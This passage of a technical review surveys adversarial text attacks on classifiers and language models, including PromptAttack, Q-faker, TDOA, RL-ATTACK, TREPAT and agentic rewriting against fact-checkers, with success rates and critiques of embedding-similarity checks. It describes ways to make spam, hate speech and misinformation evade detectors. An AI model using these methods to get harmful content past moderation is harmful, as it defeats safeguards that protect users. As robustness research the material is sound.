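Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, introduced PromptAttack, in which the target model itself writes the perturbed query. The attacker assembles a prompt from three components:

- **The original input** contains the text and its correct label.
- **The attack objective** asks for a new text with the same meaning that the model would put in a different class.
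- **The attack guidance** names one of nine kinds of edit and asks for the new text alone.

The attacker gives the model the correct label but doesn't tell it how it has classified any draft, so a text written from one such instruction is a zero-shot perturbation. The same model is both the rewriter and the target, so the attack takes two calls to it, one to write the text and one to classify it.

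A fidelity filter then checks the result with two measures. One is the share of words changed. The other is BERTScore, which matches the words of one text to the most similar words of the other, using vectors that reflect context, and combines the similarities into a score. If h_word is the share of words changed, h_BERT is the BERTScore and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds, the attacker submits

x′ if h_word(x, x′) ≤ τ₁ and h_BERT(x, x′) ≥ τ₂, and x otherwise

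When a text fails the filter, the attacker submits the original, so the attempt counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues set τ₁ at 15 per cent for character and word edits and put no limit on sentence edits. For τ₂, they used the average BERTScore for the same task in AdvGLUE, an existing collection of adversarial texts.

The 15 per cent limit is strict for short texts. It allows one changed word only if the text has at least seven words, and two only if it has at least 14. Edits that change the meaning can also pass the filter. In one example from Xu and colleagues, "really bad movies" becomes "really sad movies". This changes one letter in one of the sentence's eleven words, but "sad" is not a misspelling or a synonym of "bad".

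The table below shows how often each edit succeeded against GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. SST-2 is the set of film-review sentences mentioned earlier, and the averages cover SST-2 and five other test sets. "With examples" means the prompt also contained five examples of the edit.

| Edit | SST-2 | SST-2, with examples | Average | Average, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in up to two words | 4.3% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
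| Up to two changed letters | 17.8% | 18.9% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Up to two stray characters at the end | 3.9% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| Synonyms for up to two words | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Up to two unimportant words deleted | 4.9% | 6.2% | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Up to two neutral words added | 21.7% | 33.7% | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| A meaningless user handle at the end | 22.4% | 25.8% | 13.7% | 15.2% |
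| Paraphrase | 10.4% | 39.2% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Changed sentence structure | 17.6% | 48.9% | 11.8% | 17.0% |

Single attempts without examples succeeded between 1.4 and 22.4 per cent of the time on SST-2. Synonym replacement, which most minimal-distance attacks use, did worst. TextFooler succeeds with synonyms because it tests dozens of them at the positions that matter, while the model here had to pick two words and their replacements without testing any.

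Xu and colleagues' best-known result is a success rate of 75.23 per cent on SST-2, compared with 33.04 per cent for AdvGLUE. They achieved it by adding examples to the prompt and combining all nine edits. This "ensemble" generates one text for each edit, tests them on the target model and keeps the successful text with the highest BERTScore. Without the examples, the ensemble's success rate was 56.00 per cent.

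The ensemble therefore requires nine calls to write the texts and up to nine to test them. An attacker could make fewer test calls by submitting the texts in order of BERTScore and stopping at the first success. The choice follows a minimal-distance rule, but only among nine candidates and with closeness measured by BERTScore.

The comparison with AdvGLUE favours PromptAttack in some ways and AdvGLUE in another. AdvGLUE is a fixed collection built by attacking BERT-type models, so its success against GPT-3.5 depends on transfer. PromptAttack had up to nine attempts per original text and used the target model itself as the rewriter. But its texts had to pass a filter that Xu and colleagues did not apply to AdvGLUE, reasoning that its makers had already filtered it carefully. Counting only single attempts, 3 of the 18 settings in the table beat AdvGLUE's 33.04 per cent on SST-2, and all three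 used examples.

SST-2 was also PromptAttack's most favourable test on GPT-3.5. Across all six sets, the ensemble with examples had an average success rate of 48.34 per cent, compared with 25.51 per cent for AdvGLUE. On SST-2, examples greatly improved the attacks that paraphrase or restructure a sentence, but they made little consistent difference to these attacks on the other sets. These attacks can change any number of words, so only the BERTScore threshold prevented a rewrite from altering the sentiment.

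The nine attempts often break the same texts. If their successes on SST-2 were independent, their individual rates without examples would combine to about 68 per cent, but the ensemble reached 56. With examples, the combined rate would be about 90 per cent, but the ensemble reached 75. Some reviews are probably vulnerable to several edits and others to none, so the ensemble covers less of the space of rewordings than the number of attempts suggests.

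PromptAttack's results on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, show a drawback of using a fixed instruction. Adding examples lowered the ensemble's average success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version from 50.82 to 40.08 per cent. The model copied the format of the examples instead of learning the edit from them, and often output two sentences joined by an arrow. The filter rejected many of these outputs. An attacker who saw these failures would have changed the prompt, but a zero-shot attacker has no chance to.

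Still, a good rewriter can matter more than tailoring texts to the target model. Xu and colleagues tested the smaller Llama 2 on texts that GPT-3.5 had written to fool itself. These had an average success rate of 64.91 per cent, compared with 50.82 per cent for Llama 2's own texts. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the rates were 73.84 and 63.20 per cent. Llama 2 may be easier to fool than GPT-3.5, but that can't explain why GPT-3.5's texts worked better on it than its own.

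### A retest on newer models

In 2025, *From Insight to Exploit* included PromptAttack in a comparison on two later models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. It used the ensemble with examples and removed both parts of the fidelity filter, which should have made success easier. The success rates were close to zero:

| Texts | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 0.00% | 1.00% |
| Hate speech | 1.14% | 0.00% |
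| Toxic comments | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fake news | 0.00% | 1.15% |
| Second spam collection | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rates above zero are what a single success among 87 to 100 texts would produce. Samples this small can't distinguish a true rate of zero from a low one. An attack that fails on all of 100 texts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3 per cent, but all of these results are far below 75 per cent.

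*From Insight to Exploit* attributes the decline to progress in language models, which have become better at ignoring small perturbations. That explanation is reasonable, but the tasks changed along with the models, so the retest can't separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues tested sentiment, duplicate questions and logical relations between sentences. The sentiment of a film-review sentence can depend on one word, whereas a spam message often contains several signs of spam, such as a prize, a deadline and a phone number. Changing two words would leave most of those signs in place. The later study also attacked only spam, hateful, toxic or fake texts, so each attack had to make a harmful text look harmless. To measure the decline fairly, researchers would need to test the newer models on the same SST-2 sentences with the same filter.

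PromptAttack also uses one model as both writer and target, so a low overall success rate can mean either that the model classifies well or that it writes weak perturbations. The newer models were not robust in general, since two attacks with up to eight rounds of feedback succeeded on 25 to 100 per cent of the texts in the same study. PromptAttack's near-zero rates therefore apply only to its nine fixed instructions and don't rule out that a different single rewrite could work.

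### Paying for the search in advance

An attacker can also do the expensive work before choosing a text to attack. Q-faker, the method of Na and colleagues, and TDOA, the method of *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, both train a surrogate, a private stand-in for the target model. RL-ATTACK, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trains the attacker itself. They differ in how much access they need, both before and during an attack:

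| Attack | Preparation | Calls to the target model for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Q-faker | Train a surrogate on other data for the same task | None until the final submission |
| TDOA | Train a surrogate on 50 texts labelled by the target model | One |
| RL-ATTACK | Train an attacker on the target model's confidence scores | 13 to 16 on average |

Only Q-faker makes its single attempt without ever having received an output from the target model.

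#### Q-faker

Q-faker uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, both to write text and as the basis of its surrogate. Na and colleagues add a single classification layer with about 1,000 parameters and train only that layer, using a different dataset from the one used to train the target model. If the target is a spam filter trained on the Assassin collection, for example, the surrogate is trained on Enron emails. The attacker needs to know the target's task, which they acknowledge is a limitation, but doesn't need its data or outputs.

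The perturbed query starts with the first half of the original text, and GPT-2 then writes a new second half, one word at a time:

1. GPT-2 calculates a probability for each possible next word.
2. The surrogate calculates how a change in GPT-2's internal state would raise its classification error.
3. The attacker shifts the internal state in that direction, in ten small steps, and obtains a second set of probabilities.
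4. They combine the two sets and draw the next word from the result.

For each word, the combination is

p(word) ∝ p_original(word)^(1−λ) × p_shifted(word)^λ

Here λ sets the weight of the shifted probabilities, and ∝ means the attacker rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose GPT-2 originally gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the shift changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. With λ at 0.97, the value Na and colleagues use, the combined probabilities are about 0.21 and 0.79. The original probabilities are supposed to keep the text fluent, but at this setting they have very little influence.

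A 22-word sentence needs about 11 new words, which takes roughly 110 steps on the surrogate. The attacker runs these steps privately, so the target model receives only the finished text.

Na and colleagues tested Q-faker on 1,000 texts from each of eight collections, with a separate BERT classifier for each collection. It fooled the classifier on 54.6 and 43.3 per cent of texts in two collections of sensitive company information, but on only 5.1 and 0.7 per cent in the two spam collections. Text length may explain part of the gap. The sensitive texts average 22 and 29 words, whereas the spam texts average over 300, so the half that Q-faker preserves still contains about 150 words of spam.

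Six rival attacks were allowed ten calls per text, and most had success rates near zero. Their best rate on the spam and sensitive-information collections was 10.0 per cent. This comparison shows how the attacks perform under a tight budget, not which method is stronger. TextFooler, for example, ranks words by deleting them one at a time, so on a 22-word text it uses all ten calls before trying any synonyms.

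Q-faker's texts also lie far from their originals. On CGFake, a collection of fake reviews, their average cosine similarity was 0.55 (a distance of 0.45), compared with 0.79 for each of two word-substitution attacks. The gap was smaller on Amazon reviews, where Q-faker averaged 0.75 and the substitution attacks 0.85 and 0.78. Q-faker's Amazon texts were much more fluent, with a perplexity of 26 against 194 and 1,281. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so texts written by a language model have an advantage.

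Na and colleagues could make the text more similar to the original, or more likely to succeed as an attack, by changing how much of the original they kept. Keeping less than half raised the success rate but sharply reduced similarity. An attacker can therefore partly control the average distance, but not the distance for any particular text.

In the same experiments, giving the surrogate's guidance more weight by increasing λ improved the success rate only slightly. Much of the effect may come from replacing half the text, regardless of how the surrogate guides the replacement. If the deleted half contained the reason for the correct label, the target model would be right to change its answer. In one example from the sensitive-information data, "enrons office of the chairman" became "the same enrons group", which removes a specific detail about two people's positions.

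A human evaluation partly addresses this worry. Four people judged 50 pairs of original and perturbed texts from each collection tested. On one of the sensitive-information collections, they labelled 84 per cent of the originals and 82 per cent of the perturbed texts correctly. On spam, the figures were 97 and 94 per cent. The rewriting therefore mostly preserved the labels. Preservation of meaning scored 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5, which suggests that some content changed without affecting the label. That may be acceptable to an attacker who only needs the label to remain true. The evaluation did not include the collection with the highest success rate, 54.6 per cent.

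Q-faker's texts also transferred to larger models used as zero-shot classifiers. On a hate-speech collection, they fooled three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 42.5 to 43.9 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model only 8.8 per cent of the time. On the Assassin spam texts, the rates for all four models ranged from 2.9 to 13.0 per cent. The attacker does not need to know which model the classifier uses, but success depends heavily on the task.

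#### A surrogate trained on 50 texts

TDOA gives up some of Q-faker's independence from the target model in order to learn about it. The attacker submits 50 texts to the target and records the labels it returns. An encoder turns each text and its labels into vectors, and the attacker joins these vectors and clusters the results. The attacker trains the surrogate to predict the cluster, then perturbs each text to push the surrogate's prediction towards the cluster furthest from the text in meaning.

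Language models used as classifiers don't always choose from the list of labels, and the clusters solve this problem. A model asked to pick an emotion from a list containing "joy" may answer "happy". Both answers would probably fall into the same broad positive cluster, so the surrogate has a stable label to learn.

With one call per text, TDOA's success rate reached 50.81 per cent in these variable-label settings and exceeded 40 per cent against several language models, including some from OpenAI. This is evidence that a small sample of the target model's behaviour can replace much of a search. But the measure of success may be too generous. Under the stated criterion, an attack on a language model succeeds if the label differs from the original text's label. Taken literally, this would count a change from "happy" to "joy" as a success, even though both labels express the same judgement.

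#### Training the attacker

RL-ATTACK puts the preparation into the attacker. Chen and colleagues start from BERT's ability to fill in missing words and adjust about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters by reinforcement learning, a method that makes choices more likely when they earn a higher reward. During training, the attacker replaces words at random positions and receives the reward

r = α × (drop in confidence in the correct label) + (1 − α) × (similarity to the original)

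If the target model's confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.40 and the similarity is 0.70, the reward is 0.61 when α is 0.5 and 0.52 when α is 1. For their classification experiments, Chen and colleagues set α to 1, which removes similarity from the reward. A limit of three changed tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) keeps the texts close instead.

The tests used natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. At attack time, RL-ATTACK runs a search much like TextFooler's, limited to the three most influential tokens and up to 40 replacements for each. Because it still searches, it is not a zero-shot attack, but training improves its proposals and shortens the search.

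Against BERT, the trained attacker left the target model with lower accuracy than the untrained one on all three test sets:

| Test set | Accuracy under attack: untrained | Accuracy under attack: trained | Calls: untrained | Calls: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.73% | 2.03% | 18 | 13 |
| MNLI, matched | 3.00% | 0.90% | 14 | 15 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 2.10% | 0.80% | 32 | 16 |

Training also raised the average similarity to the original, from 0.60 to 0.65 on SNLI and by 0.10 or more on the other two datasets. Adaptation can therefore make attacks more successful while keeping them closer to the original text. But training could lower the classifier's accuracy only slightly further, because the untrained attacker had already brought it below 6 per cent. Most of the drop came from the search and from BERT's suggestions before this training.

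The call counts exclude calls made during training. Chen and colleagues argue that training calls are not a major concern because they train against cheap offline models. In these classification experiments, however, they trained against the same BERT classifier they later attacked. An attacker who can freely query the target before the attack and see its confidence scores doesn't face the constraints that motivate a zero-shot perturbation. The results show the value of adapting to a known model, but not whether an attacker trained on one classifier would do as well against another.

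The training reward also creates a validity problem, because changing a single word can change the correct label in natural language inference. If the premise describes a man asleep on a bench, changing the hypothesis from "A man is sleeping" to "A man is running" makes "contradiction" the correct label. With α at 1, the attacker receives the full reward for such a change, because the target model's confidence in the old label falls whether or not that label is still correct.

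## The case for combining one rewrite with a short search

An attacker whose first rewrite succeeds can use it as the starting point of a search for a successful text closer to the original. A zero-shot perturbation and a minimal-distance attack are then early and late stopping points of the same process.

Suppose the rewriter returns candidate C from the earlier example, "The film is a joy from beginning to end", at distance 0.21. C replaces "delight" with "joy" and "start to finish" with "beginning to end" in the original sentence, "The film is a delight from start to finish". The target model labels C negative, so the attack has succeeded. Restoring "start to finish" gives A, at distance 0.04, which the model labels correctly, while restoring "delight" gives B, at 0.09, which it still labels negative. The attacker keeps B and stops, because undoing its one remaining edit would restore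 the original.

This takes three calls, one more than sorting all the candidates by distance. It saves calls when there are many candidates, because the number of calls needed to undo edits depends on how many edits the rewrite contains, not on how many valid texts exist. Five edits leave 2^5 − 2 = 30 texts between the rewrite and the original. An attacker who undoes the edits one at a time needs at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 calls, even if the sentence has sixty million possible versions.

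### Undoing the edits a success doesn't need

The general procedure has four steps:

1. A rewriter produces a new version of the original text, and the attacker submits it.
2. If the label changes, the attacker aligns the two texts and splits the difference into small edits.
3. They undo the edits one at a time, in the same way that HQA-Attack restores original words, and keep only the removals that leave the label wrong.
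4. They stop when the text is within a chosen distance, when the call budget runs out, or when undoing any single edit would bring back the correct label.

The last condition doesn't guarantee the closest adversarial text these edits can produce. Undoing either of two edits alone may restore the correct label while undoing both keeps the error, and a search that undoes one edit at a time would miss this.

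The best evidence for undoing edits comes from HQA-Attack, which starts from random synonyms instead of a fluent rewrite. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that restores original words, the average similarity of their adversarial texts fell from 93.1 to 72.9 per cent on IMDB's long reviews, and from 87.8 to 71.6 per cent on Yelp. On the single sentences of MR, it fell only from 75.1 to 74.4 per cent. The random start changes 31 per cent of the words in an IMDB review, or about 67 words in a review of average length, and most of these changes are unnecessary. A language model's rewrite may contain fewer unnecessary changes, so restoring words could raise similarity less.

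Undoing edits also shows which changes the error depends on. If undoing one doubtful synonym substitution restores the correct label, someone should check whether that synonym changed the meaning.

### TREPAT

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, also split rewrites into small edits, but they add the edits to the original instead of removing them from the rewrite. Their early tests suggested that whole rewrites usually change too much to be useful, whereas a good adversarial text may differ from the original by one word. Their method, TREPAT, works as follows:

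1. The attacker divides the text into fragments, such as sentences or long phrases, because small language models often omit things when they rewrite longer passages.
2. A language model writes five versions of each fragment.
3. An alignment algorithm lists the edits in each version. In one example these are "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease".
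4. The attacker discards edits that only add or only delete words, since these often come from content that the language model moved elsewhere in the fragment. They also discard edits that alter more than two thirds of a fragment or a third of the whole text.
5. They apply single edits to the original, submit the results and keep the five texts that most reduce the target model's confidence in its original label. They then add further edits to those five, and continue until the label changes. This is a beam search with a width of five.
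6. If the edits run out, the language model rewrites the best text so far.

The search needs confidence scores. Przybyła and colleagues chose this so that a service could use the method to test its own filter, but an outsider who sees only the filter's decisions could not.

The experiments allowed 50 calls per text, based on estimates that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. The tasks were recognising propaganda in sentences (24 words on average), checking claims against evidence (41 words), detecting rumours in Twitter threads (320 words) and identifying hyperpartisan news articles (709 words). Each task had its own four trained target models: an older recurrent network, BERT, and versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the results are evidence about the method, not about current content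 filters.

The baselines were BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT, a faster version that skips the ranking of words by importance, and BeamAttack, which uses beam search to choose replacements. Przybyła and colleagues also tested a simple version of TREPAT that submits whole rewrites without splitting them. The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average similarity of the successful texts in brackets, on a scale from 0 to 1:

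| Task | Whole rewrites | Split edits | Most successful baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 56.3% (0.54) | 38.7% (0.71) | 34.6% (0.72) |
| Fact-checking | 64.4% (0.73) | 44.4% (0.82) | 30.9% (0.76) |
| Rumours | 17.1% (0.69) | 14.2% (0.87) | 6.3% (0.48) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 30.0% (0.90) | 18.5% (0.94) | 11.0% (0.67) |

Whole rewrites succeeded more often on every task, but split edits stayed closer to the original. Part of the gap in similarity may arise because the two versions succeeded on different texts. Those on which only whole rewrites succeeded may have needed heavier changes.

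BERT-ATTACK never succeeded on the news articles. It tests removing each word before it replaces any, so it uses up its 50 calls long before it reaches the end of a 709-word article. Przybyła and colleagues also combined success, similarity of meaning and similarity of spelling into one score. By this score, one of the two TREPAT versions came first or tied for first in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and target model. BeamAttack gained an advantage only when the researchers raised the limit to 250 calls.

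The whole-text rewrites probably left calls unused that could have gone to undoing edits. On the propaganda task they took 26 calls per text on average, including failures. If every failure used all 50 calls, the successes took only about seven, leaving 43. An attacker who used those calls to undo edits would keep the 56.3 per cent success rate, since each step preserves the error, and the distance from the original could fall but not rise. Przybyła and colleagues did not test this combination.

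Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best baseline. Where they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64 to 75 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. They judged its language more natural in 40 to 59 per cent, and favoured the baseline on fact-checking. The baseline's edits were smaller but could change the meaning more. In one case, BERT-ATTACK changed a single token, the year of a film, from 1986 to 1987, which made the claim false.

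TREPAT's faults include repetition, as in "belief beliefs". Przybyła and colleagues attribute such faults to the language model, but splitting rewrites into separate edits may also contribute, since an edit that fits one version of a sentence can clash with an edit from another. Undoing edits carries the same risk, so an attacker has to check grammar and meaning after undoing each one.

### Revising whole rewrites from yes-or-no feedback

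*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, from April 2026, uses a short search for a different purpose, to obtain the first success. The targets are fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence for a claim and then judge whether the claim is true. One language model rewrites the whole claim. If the rewrite fails, a second model revises the first model's instructions, using the target's decision and the results of checks on similarity, meaning and coherence. The process ends at the first rewrite that passes every check and receives the wrong verdict, or after ten attempts.

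The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both roles and a sample of 500 political claims. The "fixed instructions" column below shows the same attack without the second model, and the last column shows the best of four attacks that change individual words or characters:

| Target system | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions | Best token-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 19.95% | 1.16% |
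| ICL | 20.11% | 30.35% | 3.90% |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 40.34% | 2.18% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.02% | 97.02% | 26.56% |

The first three systems use language models. ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords, often found no evidence for a reworded claim, and the study counted this as an error.

The comparison with token-level attacks is uneven. Those attacks need confidence scores, which the targets don't provide, so they ran against a surrogate and depended on transfer, while the whole-text rewrites went directly to the target. The study argues that most of the gap comes from rewriting whole sentences, because even the version with fixed instructions did far better than the token-level attacks. But that version also had direct access to the target, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewriting whole sentences from the effect of direct access. A hard-label attack such as HQA-Attack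 would have been a fairer baseline, though ten calls would allow it very little searching.

The first two columns are a cleaner comparison, since both versions had the same access and up to ten attempts. Revising the instructions using feedback added 10.2 percentage points on ICL, 5.4 on Perplexity and 4.4 on Verifact, so most of the success came from drawing several rewrites from a good instruction. Because the attacker had multiple attempts, the fixed-instruction rates are not rates for a single zero-shot attempt.

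The successful rewrites were far from minimal. The original claims averaged 103 characters, and the rewrites that fooled the three modern systems averaged 148 to 159. They also used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A hedge can weaken a claim enough to change the correct verdict. The study checked for this with GPT-4o, which also wrote the rewrites, and with two similarity thresholds calibrated on human judgements of 200 other pairs. No person checked the successful rewrites. Removing the hedges one at a time would show how many of the errors depended on them.

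A defence tested in the same study suggests that this might eliminate many of the successes. When a language model simplified each claim before it reached the fact-checking system, success rates on the three modern systems fell by 48 to 65 per cent. Simplification changes many things at once, but the fall is consistent with many errors depending on the elaborate wording. If so, undoing edits to those rewrites would soon restore the correct verdict, so the attacker would have to stop far from the original.

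### A reusable sequence of attacks

Another way to shorten the search is to decide in advance which methods to try and in what order. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) starts from seven existing hard-label attacks and looks for the best sequence of three. If the first attack fails on a text, or its result breaks the quality limits, the second starts again from the original text with the remaining call budget.

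There are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible sequences. A genetic algorithm tests sequences on 100 film reviews from MR, with BERT as a local stand-in for the target model, and searches for a high success rate with few changed words. The chosen sequence runs HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker, in that order. The attacker then applies it to other datasets and models without searching again.

The attacker finds the sequence using only their own model. Testing one sequence can take 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 calls, so testing all 210 would take at most 21 million. Chen, Xiao and Liang call an exhaustive test impractical, but their algorithm keeps 30 sequences for up to ten generations, so it could test a large share of the 210. The attacker searches for a sequence only once, but still has to run a search on the target model for each text, with up to 1,000 calls per text.

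Against a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, the sequence succeeded on 42.0 per cent of SST-2 sentences, compared with 37.5 for HQA-Attack, the best single method. On Yelp the rates were 64.2 and 61.3 per cent. On Yahoo they were nearly equal, at 56.5 and 55.8, but the sequence changed 4.4 per cent of the words, compared with 2.4.

On Yahoo, a sequence of the three strongest single attacks succeeded only 49.5 per cent of the time. Because this sequence also begins with HQA-Attack, it should have done at least as well as HQA-Attack alone. The two tests may therefore have differed, so the advantage over this sequence is uncertain.

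The attacks succeed on partly different texts. The three strongest succeed on largely the same ones, so adding a weaker attack to a sequence can produce more new successes than adding another strong one. An attacker who fails from one starting point may therefore do better to try another than to keep refining.

### How the starting point limits the result

This is also the main objection to undoing edits. The search can only reach texts that use some of the first rewrite's edits and no others. If R is the set of edits in the rewrite and x_S is the original with only the edits in S applied, the best possible result is

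min d(E(x), E(x_S)) over all S ⊆ R, subject to f(x_S) ≠ f(x)

Suppose a fourth candidate, D, reads "The film is a delight from start to close", lies at distance 0.06 and also fools the model. None of C's edits introduces "close", so undoing them leads to B, at distance 0.09, and never to D.

The limit is even stricter when a rewrite restructures the whole sentence, because it may not split into edits that make sense separately. If it doesn't, the attacker must choose between the full rewrite and the original.

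Several developers of hard-label attacks make a similar objection to starting from a heavily changed text. According to *LimeAttack* (2023), the starting text limits both the success rate and the quality of the result, so LimeAttack builds on the original text instead. Guo and colleagues add that greedy methods can change fewer and fewer positions as they run. HQA-Attack, for instance, restores original words and then looks for better synonyms only at the positions that still differ from the original.

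Experiments support the objection mainly when calls are scarce. Liang and colleagues allowed 100 calls per text to attack DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. LimeAttack succeeded on 27.8 per cent of SST-2 sentences, and TextHoaxer, which starts from random synonyms, on 20.0 per cent. With 1,000 calls, Chen, Xiao and Liang found the opposite order, with 31.6 per cent for LimeAttack and 36.6 per cent for TextHoaxer. On Yelp's longer reviews, LimeAttack succeeded on 19.0 per cent and TextHoaxer on 63.8 per cent. The two studies set different limits on quality, so only the order of the attacks can be compared between them. The reversal depends on the target model, since LimeAttack stayed well ahead on Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning, even with 1,000 calls.

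These experiments started from random substitutions and measured success within limits on quality, not distance to the closest adversarial text. They show that a poor start can add many calls to the search, but not how far a language model's rewrite typically is from the closest adversarial text.

An attacker can reduce the problem by starting from several rewrites. PromptAttack chooses among nine candidates but doesn't refine the one it chooses. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) starts with several zero-shot paraphrases of a research paper's abstract and submits the paper with each one to a language model that reviews it. The attacker then gives the paraphrases and their review scores to another language model, which writes new versions intended to score higher. This attack is designed to improve the review rather than reduce the distance, but starting from several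 paraphrases would also suit a minimal-distance attack.

If each rewrite has a 20 per cent chance of containing the edits that the closest adversarial text needs, the chance that at least one of five independent rewrites contains them is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because rewrites from one language model tend to resemble each other. The attacker must also test and reduce each rewrite, so five starts can take up to five times as many calls as one.

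## Whether embedding distance measures the quality of an attack

Supporters of minimal-distance attacks assume that texts closer to the original in embedding space keep more of its meaning and that their changes are harder to notice. Critics doubt both assumptions, because an encoder can give similar vectors to texts that share most of their words but contradict each other.

Adding "not" to the review "The film is a delight from start to finish" reverses its verdict but keeps all nine original words. The paraphrase "I enjoyed every minute of this movie" has the same verdict as the original, though the two share no words. A good measure of quality would place the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation.

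### Reversals and paraphrases

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured cases like these in software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One instruction was to withhold a study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a similarity of 0.9608, or a distance of about 0.04. With the same encoder, 15 faithful rewrites of instructions had similarities from 0.869 to 0.993, so the farthest was more than three times as far from its original as the reversal was.

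The software flagged a rewrite only when its similarity fell below 0.60, so it missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, whose similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. Rewrites that weakened an obligation, for example from "must" to "should", were harder to detect than negations. In one of the two test sets, every one of them scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

Frias also tested seven encoders in nine configurations on 20 short texts. Each text had a reversal, which changed its meaning by changing few words, and a faithful restatement in mostly new words. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the vector farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

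As Frias points out, that result exaggerates the fault, because the reversals shared about 72 per cent of their distinct words with the original and the restatements only 6 per cent. When the overlap in wording was equal, reversals moved the vector farther than faithful rewrites in 29 of 36 comparisons. With heavy overlap, the two best encoders gave a faithful rewrite a higher similarity than a reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

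Embeddings reflect meaning, but differences in wording can affect the distance between them more than differences in meaning do. How much this matters depends on which texts the attacker compares. In a word-substitution attack, all the candidates share most of their words with the original, so a good encoder can help choose between them. If the attacker also allows free paraphrases, substitutions will tend to score as closer to the original than paraphrases, even when the substitutions change the meaning.

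Frias's paper is a single-author preprint with ten pairs of texts per condition, one annotator and texts from a single language model, so the exact rates are uncertain. Frias cites an earlier example of the basic pattern, a 2019 study of biomedical sentences by Blagec and colleagues. In that study, negated and antonym pairs had average similarities of 0.93 to 0.999, higher than those of pairs that really were similar.

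The fault is especially problematic for a minimal-distance attack. A perfect classifier would label the negated review negative, and the search would count the change of label as a success at a very small distance. Only the definition of V(x), the set of valid texts, can exclude the negated review, and attackers often define that set with the same kind of similarity measure.

### What readers make of perturbed texts

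For *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared perturbed reviews with their originals. For each combination of attack and dataset, they judged 100 successful texts, with ten ratings per text. On the scale from 1 to 5, a 4 meant the worker agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier genetic attack 2.70, although both attacks already set limits on similarity.

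Some of the changes are plainly wrong. In one review, TextFooler turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

The researchers then looked for limits that matched human judgement. They generated texts at five thresholds of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ratings for 100 texts at each. They chose 0.98, where judges agreed on average that the meaning survived. They also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its substitute, and added a grammar checker. The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT before and after these changes:

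| Texts | Meaning rating: before | Meaning rating: after | Success rate: before | Success rate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

These results give some support to both critics and defenders of embedding distance. Ratings rose when the limits tightened, so similarity carries information about meaning. But most of the attack's original successes were texts that the stricter limits exclude.

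The lower success rates do not measure exactly how often a valid attack exists, because a strict limit also rejects some texts that readers would accept, and the search tried only word substitutions. The limit on individual words also reduced success more than the limit on whole texts. On MR, removing the word limit raised success from 10.6 to 52.9 per cent, while removing the whole-text limit raised it to 28.7 per cent.

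Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study with 378 participants, nine word-based attacks and more than 3,000 texts. The attacks had all fooled DistilBERT classifiers trained on film or business reviews. Each participant read five perturbed texts mixed with five unrelated originals, and said what sentiment each text expressed and whether a computer had altered it. Participants then judged four more perturbed texts, first alone and then beside their originals.

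| Attack | Sentiment labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
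| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

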